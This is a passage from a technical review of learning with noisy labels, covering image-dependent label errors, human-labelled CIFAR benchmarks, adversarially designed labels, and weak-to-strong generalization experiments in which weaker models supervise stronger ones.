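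On handwritten zeros and sevens, this classifier had an error rate of 2 percent when 40 percent of the labels were flipped, compared with 31 percent for the logistic loss. With 49 percent flipped, the error rates were 34 percent and 48 percent. The factor 1 − 2f is then only 0.02, and results varied widely between runs. The unhinged loss did not work well with deep networks. In tests by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, it scored 50 percent at telling odd digits from even ones, which is chance, even when every label was correct.

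### How far averaging goes

Each two-class label carries little information, but there is also less to learn. Suppose 50,000 images fall into two clean clusters of 25,000, and the labels are 55 percent accurate with independent errors. In each cluster, correct labels outnumber incorrect ones by 2,500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 157. The lead is therefore about 16 standard deviations, compared with 14 for CIFAR-10 and 7 for CIFAR-100 at the same stated noise rate. Together the labels carry about 360 bits, and naming the two clusters takes one bit. Rolnick and colleagues trained accurate digit classifiers when the correct label led by one percentage point, which with two classes would mean labels that are 50.5 percent accurate.

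The low information per label matters when the groups of similar images are smaller. With two classes, the correct label needs about 900 similar images to lead its rival by three standard deviations, compared with about 240 on CIFAR-10. Two-class categories are often broad, and a network may have to learn many kinds of example within each. If each class of 25,000 images were split evenly into 100 kinds with nothing in common, each kind would have 250 images. The correct label would then lead by only 1.6 standard deviations, and the majority label would be wrong for about one kind in eighteen. With ten times as many images, the lead would be 5 standard deviations and the majority label would almost never be wrong, as long as the errors stayed independent.

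## Errors that depend on the image

Averaging over similar images cannot remove an error that those images share. Suppose two people label the same images as cats or dogs, and each is right 60 percent of the time. The first makes mistakes at random, so any image has a 40 percent chance of a wrong label. The second is always right about bright images, which make up 60 percent of the collection, and always wrong about dark ones.

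If equal shares of the cat and dog pictures are dark, both labellers have the same transition matrix. With unlimited pictures, a student that learns the most common label for each kind of picture classifies every picture correctly under the first labeller. Under the second, it calls every dark cat a dog, and its accuracy stays at 60 percent. Its answers match every label it was trained on, so the errors can't be detected from the labels alone.

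### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, describe this difference with relative signal strength, a number for each image that compares how clearly the noisy labels favour a class with how clearly the truth does. For two classes, let η be the probability that an image truly belongs to the first class and q the probability that its label names that class. Then

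strength = (q − ½) / (η − ½), or 0 if this is negative.

If every picture clearly shows a cat or a dog, the strength is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 for every picture labelled by the first person. For the second person, it is 1 on the bright pictures. On the dark ones, the formula gives (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1, which counts as 0.

With more classes, the strength is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

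(highest label probability − label probability of j) / (highest true probability − true probability of j),

where 0/0 counts as infinite. If the true class is certain, this equals the margin for that one image, or zero if a wrong label is the most common. Averaged over the whole collection, both labellers have a margin of 20 points, so the average margin cannot tell them apart any more than the noise rate can.

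Errors that depend on the image can be harmless, and the damage comes from images for which a wrong label is the most common. Zhu and colleagues prove that if every image clearly belongs to one class, the error rate can vary by any amount between images without making the most common label wrong, as long as each image gets its correct label more often than any other. If images can be ambiguous, a guarantee for every possible dataset requires symmetric noise at each image, but the rate may still differ between images.

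### What any method can guarantee

Suppose that at most a share ε of the images have a strength of κ or less, and that there are n training images. The excess error is the student's error rate minus the lowest rate any classifier could reach. Zhu and colleagues prove that for every learning method there is some problem of this kind on which the expected excess error is at least

(K − 1)/K · ε + a term of order (1/κ) · √(1/n),

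where K is the number of classes. For a student that ignores the noise and picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels, the expected excess error is never more than

ε + a term of order (1/κ) · √(V/n),

where V measures how flexible the available classifiers are. This leaves out logarithmic factors and assumes that the best classifier for the noisy labels is among those available. More images shrink the second term in each formula but not the first.

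For the first labeller, ε is zero for any κ below 0.2, so the excess error can shrink to zero. The factor 1/κ is about five times as large as with perfect labels, so reaching the same bound takes about 25 times as many images. For the second labeller, ε is 0.4, so the lower bound is 20 percent and the upper bound is 40 percent, which is also the student's final error rate in the example.

The lower bound comes from a case in which the labels on some images do not depend on the true class. Any answer for those images is a guess, which is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K when there are K classes. A student that knew which images had unreliable labels, but not what was wrong with them, could guess at random on those and reach 20 percent error in the example. Zhu and colleagues consider that knowledge unrealistic. With ten classes, having it would hardly help, since the two bounds would be 36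 and 40 percent.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is close to the best strategy, because no other method can guarantee much better results without further assumptions. Another method may still do far better in practice. The result also gives little support for training a whole deep network on noisy labels, because such a network is flexible enough to make the second term large. The researchers recommend learning features without labels first, then fitting a simple classifier to the noisy labels.

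### Assumptions that escape the bound

A few true labels would be enough to reveal the second labeller's pattern of errors. If someone checked 100 random pictures, they would find about 40 wrong labels, all on dark pictures. With only two classes, the student could then reverse the label on every dark picture. Another labeller who makes mistakes on different pictures would also help, since the disagreements would show which pictures to check.

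Similarity between images can make up for the missing information if dark pictures of cats look more like bright pictures of cats than like pictures of dogs. Relabelling methods depend on this assumption, which fails if the dark pictures form groups of their own.

A student too limited to tell dark pictures from bright ones can also avoid learning the second labeller's errors. Every group of pictures that it can recognise has 60 percent correct labels, so the second labeller is as useful to it as the first. The outcome therefore depends on whether the student can recognise the images that its labeller gets wrong, and so on the student as well as the labels.

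### Errors made by people

Human errors on CIFAR images are closer to the first labeller's than to the second's. The evidence comes mainly from CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each picture. Workers earned three cents for every ten pictures, with bonuses for those who labelled many. The researchers rejected answers that followed an obvious pattern but did not use the true labels to screen workers.

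Individual workers mislabelled about 18 percent of the pictures, and a majority vote among the three workers reduced this to 9.0 percent. The vote can be wrong only when at least two of the three labels are wrong. If the workers' errors were independent and every picture were equally hard, that would happen for at most 8.3 percent of the pictures. The actual error rate is higher, so the errors are somewhat concentrated on certain pictures. All three workers gave the same wrong label to about 0.5 percent of the pictures.

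The set with "40 percent" human noise is an artificial selection from these labels. Whenever at least one of the three workers was wrong, Wei and colleagues kept a wrong label, which produced an error rate of 40.2 percent. If each worker mislabels a picture 21 percent of the time, that picture gets a wrong label in this "worst" set about half the time.

CIFAR-100N has one label per picture. Workers chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it, with an example picture for each class. They picked the wrong class for 40.2 percent of the pictures and the wrong group for 25.6 percent. Some of these answers are defensible. For example, when a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, the official label was "flatfish" but workers tended to choose "man". For a few classes, including pine tree, shrew and streetcar, the most common label was wrong.

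To test whether the errors depended on the image, Wei and colleagues divided the images of each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters, using the features of a network trained on true labels. If the noise depended only on the class, the same errors should be about equally common in all five clusters. In the human labels, their frequency varied between clusters by far more than chance would explain.

Wei and colleagues also generated synthetic labels that confused classes at the same rates as the human labels, but whose errors did not depend on the individual image. The difference in accuracy between training on these and on the human labels isolates the effect of that dependence. On the "worst" set, ordinary training did 9.0 points better with the synthetic labels, Co-teaching+ 2.6 points better and DivideMix only 0.3. On CIFAR-100, the differences were 1.2, −0.6 and 0.7 points, respectively.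 Human errors are harder to learn from than symmetric ones, but for DivideMix most of the difficulty seems to come from which classes people confuse rather than which images they mislabel.

The table compares these methods with linear classifiers that Zhu and colleagues trained by ordinary logistic regression, with no correction for the noise. They chose the regression's settings using only noisy labels. ProMix was the strongest method on the benchmark's public leaderboard in May 2024.

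| Method | CIFAR-10N, one worker (17% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, "worst" (40%) | CIFAR-100N (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Co-teaching+ | 89.7% | 83.3% | 57.9% |
| DivideMix | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| ProMix | 97.4% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| Linear, contrastive features from CIFAR | 91.7% | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| Linear, DINOv2 features | 98.8% | 95.7% | 83.2% |

The accuracy in the last row depends heavily on the 142 million outside images used to train DINOv2. With true labels, the same linear classifier scores 99.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 92.9 percent on CIFAR-100, so human labeling errors lower its accuracy by 3.5 and 9.7 points. The classifier's simplicity limited these drops. When Zhu and colleagues then trained the whole network, using a smaller DINOv2 model, accuracy with true CIFAR-10 labels rose from 96.1 to 98.2 percent, but accuracy with the "worst" labels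 fell from 91.1 to 67.4 percent.

They also compared linear classifiers trained on true and on "worst" labels, and estimated that the signal strength is zero on at most 4 percent of the images, although 40 percent of the labels are wrong. The estimate only covers errors that a linear classifier can learn, so the region might be larger for a more flexible student. CIFAR-10N also mixes the answers of many workers, so their individual blind spots partly cancel, which would not happen with a single labeller.

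### Where the errors fall

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) report in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that wrong labels do the most damage on pictures that clearly show their class. These errors can create a new boundary in the middle of a class, whereas errors on ambiguous pictures move the boundary between two classes a little. In the worst case, each of the clear pictures gets the label of its second most plausible class. In a test with ten clusters of points in a plane, this kind of noise significantly lowered a small network's accuracy with only 10 or 20 percent of the labels wrong.

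Under class-dependent noise, the correct label stops being the most common at an error rate that depends on how many wrong classes share the errors. That rate is 50 percent for one wrong class, as in pair flipping, and 67 percent for two that share the errors equally.

Oyen and colleagues then compared class-dependent and image-dependent errors on CIFAR-10. They measured visual similarity with an image hash, a short code computed from the pixels without training. In the class-dependent version, labels changed to the one or two most similar classes. In the image-dependent version, the changes also depended on how close each image was to those classes. The table shows clean-test accuracy averaged over four methods: co-teaching, mixup, SCE and CleanLab, which removes suspect examples before training.

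| Wrong labels | One wrong class: class-dependent | One wrong class: image-dependent | Two wrong classes: class-dependent | Two wrong classes: image-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| 60% | 18.1% | 31.6% | 55.9% | 44.8% |
| 80% | 6.6% | 16.1% | 6.9% | 16.7% |

With two wrong classes, dependence on the image lowered accuracy by 5 points at 40 percent noise and 11 points at 60 percent, but raised it by 10 points at 80 percent. If both labellers were right only 40 percent of the time, the random one would make the wrong label the most common for every picture, and a student with unlimited data would get everything wrong. The image-dependent one would still teach the student 40 percent of the pictures correctly. Concentrating the errors on some images and sparing others therefore lowers accuracy while random noise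 would leave the correct label the most common, and raises it once random noise would not. The result for one wrong class at 40 percent noise does not fit this explanation as well, but there the higher average under image-dependent noise comes entirely from SCE.

### Labels built to defeat the methods

In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) designed label errors to be as harmful as possible. They trained a network on true CIFAR labels for 120 epochs and kept a running score of how badly each class label would fit each picture. They then gave the worst-fitting labels to the pictures where the misfit was greatest. The resulting errors tend to lie far from the class boundaries and close to one another.

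When label errors depend on the image, a network fits the wrong labels first, so selecting the examples with the smallest loss keeps mislabeled ones. The table gives the best accuracies on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Symmetric noise follows the exclusion convention, in which a corrupted label is never the true class. The instance-dependent noise is generated with an earlier synthetic method.

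| Wrong labels | Ordinary: symmetric | Ordinary: instance-dependent | Ordinary: BadLabel | DivideMix: symmetric | DivideMix: instance-dependent | DivideMix: BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 76.8% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 84.8% |
| 40% | 79.9% | 78.9% | 58.8% | 95.1% | 85.8% | 58.4% |
| 60% | 69.8% | 69.0% | 39.6% | 94.8% | 81.6% | 28.4% |
| 80% | 43.0% | 55.3% | 17.8% | 82.0% | 59.1% | 6.9% |

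Under BadLabel, the accuracy of ordinary training stays within about three points of the share of correct labels, even at its best epoch. This is the result the second labeller would produce. Early stopping doesn't help, because the network gets the mislabelled pictures wrong even early in training.

The middle columns matter more for practice, because real labellers don't make errors designed to defeat a particular algorithm. Ordinary training reaches nearly the same best accuracy with instance-dependent noise as with symmetric noise, and a higher one at 80 percent noise. But DivideMix loses 13 points at 60 percent noise and 23 at 80 percent, where its lead over ordinary training shrinks from 39 points to less than 4. Much of what DivideMix gains at extreme noise rates therefore depends on the errors being random.

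Zhang and colleagues also found a way to undo much of the damage. After a short warm-up, they shift every label slightly in the direction that raises its loss most. This raises the loss more for wrong labels than for correct ones, so the method can separate the two. Their version of DivideMix, which uses this step once at the start, reached 86.7 percent accuracy with 40 percent BadLabel noise and 76.5 percent with 60 percent noise.

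Both scores are far above the accuracy of the labels. They are consistent with the lower bound because the method uses an additional regularity in how networks fit these errors. That regularity may not hold for other kinds of noise. With 80 percent symmetric noise, the modified method scored 61.6 percent, 20 points below the original DivideMix.

### Few tests above 50 percent

Zhu and colleagues also tested a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 with another synthetic form of instance-dependent noise. Accuracy was 98.2 percent with 30 percent of the labels wrong, 93.4 percent with 40 percent wrong and 74.7 percent with 50 percent wrong. Under symmetric noise, their classifier on DINOv2 features still scored 99.1 percent at 50 percent noise and 95.5 percent at 80 percent. They do not say which features they used in the instance-dependent test, but those features must have been about as good as DINOv2's,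 since accuracy was 99.1 percent at the lowest noise rate. They did not test instance-dependent noise above 50 percent, and accuracy had already begun to fall steeply by that rate.

How much instance-dependent errors hurt also depends on the method. In the 2025 tests by Ma and colleagues on tissue images, these errors did far more harm to ordinary training than to co-teaching. In Yuan and colleagues' 2025 comparison of selection rules, they removed most of the best rule's lead over small-loss selection.

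Few image collections have high rates of natural label errors. Wei and colleagues list estimated error rates of 38 percent for Clothing1M, 20 percent for the food collection Food-101N and 8 percent for Animal-10N. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) introduced an exception, the first benchmark with controlled amounts of label noise from the web. According to Wei and colleagues, the benchmark covers noise levels from 0 to 80 percent in two collections, one with 100 classes of everyday objects and animals and one with 196 types of car.

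Web labels contain realistic errors but make comparison harder. Oyen and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with such labels also changed the kind of image, so the labels alone may not explain a difference in accuracy. How the errors depend on the image is also unknown. For error rates well above 50 percent, most of the evidence on image-dependent errors therefore still comes from synthetic noise, and the results depend on how that noise is generated.

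### Labels from weaker networks

A trained network without randomness gives a picture the same label every time. If each picture's class is certain, the network's labels have a relative signal strength of 1 where it is right and 0 where it is wrong, like the second labeller's. In *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019) ran the image experiment closest to this kind of weak supervision.

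In one experiment, three networks of different designs learned from true labels for only 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 20 percent of those in CIFAR-100. These networks labelled the remaining images, and a 100-layer DenseNet was then trained on the resulting labels. The three weak networks made plausible mistakes, such as confusing cats with dogs rather than with cars.

Lee and colleagues also tested their own method, RoG, which keeps the trained student's features but replaces its final classifier. For each labelled class, RoG looks for the half of the images whose features are most tightly grouped, on the assumption that wrongly labelled images are scattered outliers. It then classifies new images by their distance from the centres of these groups.

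| Labels from | Correct labels | Student, ordinary training | Student with RoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 68% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 62% | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 66% | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 66% | 50.7% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 63% | 50.7% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 63% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the student ended within three points of its labels' accuracy. The same design reached 94.1 percent with true labels, so even with VGG's labels, the best case, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap. On CIFAR-100, the student ended well below its labels' accuracy. Part of that shortfall may be an artefact, because the stated label accuracies may include the images with true labels. If they do, the weak networks were right on only 54 to 58 percent of the images they labelled themselves.

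Methods that work against random errors helped little when the labels came from weak networks. Lee and colleagues tried two versions of bootstrapping, which mixes each label with the network's prediction, and two corrections based on a transition matrix. All four stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary training on both datasets. One of those corrections had added 14 points in a test with a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent symmetric noise. D2L, which also mixes labels with predictions, had added 23 points in that test, but with the weak networks' labels it lowered accuracy, by 11 points in one CIFAR-10 case. RoG gained 9 points on a DenseNet with 40 percent symmetric noise, but only one or two with the weak networks' labels on CIFAR-10. The weak network gave its wrong labels to pictures that look alike, so they are not scattered outliers.

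These results are from 2019, before DivideMix, and none of the methods in this test used strong augmentation or treated suspect images as unlabelled. The student also had little advantage over its supervisors. One supervisor was the same kind of network trained on fewer images, and the student had no pretrained features that might have produced different answers.

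## When the labels come from a weaker model

In the image experiment by Lee and colleagues, the student started with no learned features and ended up about as accurate as its labels. A student that has already learned useful features might do better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues tested this by using small pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family to supervise larger ones.

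Burns and colleagues say the supervisors' errors depend on the input and are much harder to handle than uniform noise. Their main tests use 22 language datasets, each converted to two classes of roughly equal size. In SciQ, for example, each item pairs a science question with a proposed answer, and the model judges whether the answer is correct. The supervisor learned from true labels on half of each dataset, then labelled the other half with a probability for each class.

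Students beat their supervisors in almost every test, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20 percent of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50 percent. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap when trained by the smallest supervisors. They recovered about 10 percent when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person would prefer.

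More labels would not necessarily help. The theorem of Priebe and colleagues guarantees the best possible accuracy under symmetric noise with unlimited data. When the labels come from a weaker model, Burns and colleagues expect the opposite, because a student that fits unlimited weak labels perfectly copies its supervisor and recovers none of the gap. The student can improve on its supervisor only if something keeps it from copying.

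### Errors that the student can copy

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of copying on SciQ with linear classifiers. For each item, they took the internal activations of a medium-sized model, a long list of numbers. Each supervisor used only the first part of the list, while the student used all of it, so the student could copy any supervisor exactly by giving the remaining numbers no weight. The supervisors learned from 10,000 items with true labels, then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

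The student did not improve substantially on these supervisors. It agreed with their answers much more often than those answers were correct, so it had learned many of their errors. Burns and colleagues then flipped true labels at random until their error rate matched each supervisor's. The student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. Only the pattern of errors differed between the two experiments, so this is the cleanest available comparison between random noise and weak supervision.

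They also mixed the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. Suppose a supervisor is right 75 percent of the time and a fifth of its labels are then flipped, which leaves the labels 65 percent accurate. A student that reaches 75 percent is ten points more accurate than its labels, but only because it has averaged away the random flips. The supervisor's own errors remain.

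The pattern of errors also mattered in full fine-tuning. For each language dataset, Burns and colleagues compared six sets of labels with the same accuracy. One set came from the weak model, and another had labels flipped at random. A third had wrong labels on the longest items, and a fourth on the shortest. For the last two, they used a strong model trained on true labels. In one set they flipped the labels of the items on which that model was least confident, and in the other, those of the items it got right with the most confidence.

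The students' accuracy varied widely between the six sets. It often improved throughout training with random flips, but with the weak model's labels it often rose and then fell as the student learned that model's errors. Students learned the errors on long items much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect. Burns and colleagues warn that random noise makes good results easy to get but imitates human errors poorly.

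In an extreme version of the experiment, every item included a sentence stating the weak model's answer, so a student model could copy it by reading. Ordinary training recovered 0.2 percent of the performance gap, compared with about 20 percent on the original tasks.

Without such help, large students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than small students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data is limited. They also note that future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make human errors easier to copy.

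### Noisy-label tools on weak labels

Burns and colleagues tried several standard defences against label noise, most of them without success:

- Generalized cross-entropy, a loss that gives less influence to labels the model considers improbable, was no better than ordinary cross-entropy.
- Adding random noise to the weak labels made the supervisor harder to copy early in training but did not improve the final result. Random flips weaken correct and wrong labels alike, so where the supervisor is consistently wrong, its answer is still the most common one.
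- Training the student to give the same answer to an item and a rephrased version of it did not help on the datasets they tried. Strong augmentation, a similar idea for images, had greatly improved DivideMix under heavy symmetric noise.
- Stronger weight decay, dropout and averaging the weights over training did not help either.

These were preliminary experiments, and Burns and colleagues did not tune each method fully, so better versions may work.

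Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the weak supervisor was most confident. This improved results when the weak labels were about 60 percent accurate but stopped helping at around 70 to 80 percent. The supervisors' confidence was usually a good guide to their accuracy, so the selected labels were probably more accurate than average. With a better supervisor, this gain may no longer make up for discarding most of the data.

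Early stopping could help more if we knew when to stop. On the language tasks, choosing the stopping time with true labels raised the performance gap recovered by 15 percentage points over the end of training, and by 10 points over a stopping time chosen with weak labels. On the task of predicting preferences, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning a general pattern in the errors, whereas image networks usually memorise individual wrong labels over many epochs.

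The weak labels did less damage to the students' internal features than to their answers. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the original model's features averaged 72 percent accuracy. That average rose to 78 percent when the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, and to 82 percent when it was first fine-tuned on true labels.

Learning without labels also helped, as it did with images. For the preference task, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which reply people had preferred. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered rose by 10 to 20 points.

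### The confidence loss

The most successful method on the language tasks was an extra loss term that rewards the student for keeping to its own answers. For one example, let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to the first class. Let h be 1 if the student's own probability for that class is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The student then trains by cross-entropy on the target

target = (1 − α) · w + α · h.

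The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.2 probability of being correct, but the student's probability is above the threshold. Ordinary training would push the student towards 0.2. With α at 0.75, the target is instead 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.8, and the student's own answer outweighs any label the supervisor could give.

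This is a form of bootstrapping, and Burns and colleagues point out the connection to M-correction. Unlike M-correction, the confidence loss uses the same α for every example, so it does not estimate which labels are wrong.

The threshold moves with each batch so that exactly half of the student's answers count as the first class. Like DivideMix's equal-shares term, this uses knowledge of how common each class is. It was safe here because the datasets were balanced. Burns and colleagues found that the balancing made little difference in most cases but helped a lot in a few. For unbalanced classes, they would estimate each class's share from the supervisor's predictions, which may themselves be biased.

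With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median performance gap recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. It made students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, it reduced the advantage of using true labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop training from 15 points to about 5. For small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

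Bootstrapping had barely changed the results when Lee and colleagues tried it on weak networks' labels. Their student's predictions came from those labels, whereas the GPT-4 student could also draw on its pretraining, which probably explains much of the difference. When each item included the supervisor's answer, the confidence loss recovered only 4.6 percent of the gap on average, with large variation between tasks.

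### A weak supervisor for images

The language students may have seen similar questions and answers during pretraining, which would inflate their results. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues ran an image experiment with students that had never been trained on class labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The students were linear classifiers on frozen features from DINO, a label-free pretraining method and the predecessor of DINOv2. AlexNet labelled 40,000 ImageNet pictures for them, and another 10,000 served as the test set.

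| DINO network | AlexNet | Student on AlexNet's labels | Student on true labels | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so weak-to-strong generalization does not require a student that has already seen the correct labels. The student with better features was more accurate but closed less of the gap, leaving nearly 11 points.

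Random errors at a similar rate reduce accuracy much less. With about half of the labels wrong at random, *LiLAW*'s linear classifier lost less than six points on its variant of CIFAR-100. If the noisy labels count as the supervisor, the classifier recovered about 80 percent of the gap. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, 50 percent symmetric noise lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.2 points.

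Those datasets have fewer classes and more images per class, and *LiLAW* also adjusts the weight of each example. Burns and colleagues did not repeat the ImageNet test with random errors, so the comparison is only approximate. But a simple count suggests random errors would do little harm on ImageNet too. Each class has about 40 training pictures. If AlexNet's 43.4 percent of errors were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, about 23 of the 40 would have the correct label, and the other 17 would rarely share a wrong one. AlexNet's actual errors probably repeat the same few confusions between similar classes, so the student can learn them.

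### When a student corrects its supervisor

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that the usual noise models do not fit labels from a weaker model, because its errors are not random. Their theory instead relies on the student, the model trained on those labels, treating similar inputs alike. Suppose the weaker model mislabels a film review but labels its paraphrases correctly. A student that gives the review and its paraphrases the same answer can't copy this error without also getting the paraphrases wrong.

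Their bound applies to each class separately. Let α be the share of the class that the supervisor mislabels, which must be below one half, and let d be the share on which the student disagrees with the supervisor. The expansion c measures how closely the correctly labelled examples are connected to the mislabelled ones. Roughly, any large enough fraction s of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours that make up at least a fraction c·s of the mislabelled ones. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer and d is not too large, then

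student's error ≤ d + α · (1 − 3c/2).

The bound guarantees that the student outperforms the supervisor when d is less than 1.5·c·α. A further term accounts for a student that sometimes gives neighbours different answers.

Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. The student was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained sentence model. The student's figures are the worst of five runs.

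| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement with the supervisor (d) | 12% | 29% |
| Disagreement below which improvement is guaranteed | 14% | 25% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews without a label | 16% | 29% |

As the bound suggested, the student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews but did not reduce errors overall on positive ones. It also did much better than chance on reviews that the supervisor had not labelled. The test covers only one dataset, and the expansion values are estimates from machine-written paraphrases.

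A different student could have learned nothing useful from the same labels. Lang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that counts individual words. It can match the rule perfectly by weighting only "incredible" and "horrible", but it would then have no basis for judging reviews that contain neither word. The SciQ student could also represent its supervisor's rule exactly.

A student that improves on its supervisor must disagree with it. With two classes, the gain in accuracy can't exceed the share of inputs on which the two disagree, so going from 60 to 80 percent accuracy requires disagreement on at least a fifth of the inputs. For errors measured on predicted probabilities, Yao and colleagues prove that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on weak labels reduces the disagreement and therefore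 the possible improvement.

The student can correct the supervisor's mistakes only if it knows something the supervisor doesn't. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses small networks on a task that requires an easy skill and a hard one. The supervisor can learn only the easy skill, while the student already has some of the hard one from pretraining. The weak labels can teach the student the easy skill, but too much training on them can erase the hard one. This would explain why accuracy often rose and then fell in the language experiments.

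*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives a similar explanation of how a student that is 60 percent accurate can reach 75 percent after training on labels from a supervisor that is 70 percent accurate. It compares the supervisor's and student's answers before training in 12 pairs of open models. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the two models complement each other.

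### Choosing supervisors

Li and Cai derive an exact formula for linear students that predict numbers and fit the labels as closely as their features allow. With unlimited data, the reduction in average squared error is

gain = B − A,

where B is the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent, and A is the error the student would have with true labels. If the student can represent all of the supervisor's errors, B is zero and no gain is possible.

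Unlabelled data are not enough to measure this gain. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors' predictions and trained students, but different true answers. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the error by 1 in one situation and lowers it by 3 in the other. Choosing correctly between supervisors therefore requires some true labels or further assumptions. The number of true labels needed depends mainly on how many supervisors there are to choose from, and much less on the student's complexity.

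In a simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. All of Li and Cai's experiments are simulations, and the theory does not cover full fine-tuning of a language model.

### Choosing labels

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a weak supervisor's label is correct. The network takes as input the supervisor's activations at the end of its answer. It learns from a dataset with true labels, then scores the supervisor's answers on other data, and the student trains on the highest-scoring answers. In the table, each student trained on the same number of examples in all three conditions. The questions are multiple-choice, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

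| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Selected weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Questions, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

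With selection, scores on the multiple-choice questions were nearly as high as with true labels. This is much better than the 2023 results, but selection relies on true labels from a related dataset. The network transferred well between datasets with the same kind of answer and less well from one kind of task to another. On chess, OLMo2-13B still scored 13 points lower with selection than with true labels.

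The second column shows a weakness of measuring the performance gap recovered. With random weak labels, OLMo2-13B recovered 83 percent of the gap between supervisor and true labels on the multiple-choice questions. But it was already far better than its supervisor before training, and the weak labels added less than one point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student, which gives 12 percent for random weak labels and 96 percent for selected ones. In some of Burns and colleagues' chess tests, training on a much weaker model's labels made students less accurate.

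On chess, training on the selected weak labels beat training on true labels mostly because of which puzzles the method chose. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the selected labels with the dataset's own, Qwen3-14B still scored 43.6 percent, compared with 39.9 percent when trained on randomly chosen puzzles with true labels. About 95 percent of the selected labels for Qwen3 were correct, and some of the supposed errors were good moves that the dataset did not list. The selected puzzles were easier on average, but choosing easy puzzles without the filter did not help a student of this size.

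Good selection also made it worthwhile to train a series of models, each on labels from the one before. On chess, Qwen3-14B reached 48.2 percent at the end of such a chain, compared with 44.1 percent when the smallest model labelled its data directly. Without selection, the chain added only one point.

Labels can also be selected by agreement. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Several labellers vote on whether each step is correct. The method then measures how far they agree on that step and on the 20 most similar ones, and uses that agreement to choose a varied training set. On a cell type held out of training, a model trained on 100,000 selected examples scored about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for one trained on all 351,000. When a different model generated the reasoning,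 the full set scored 70.6 and the best selection scored 69.7.

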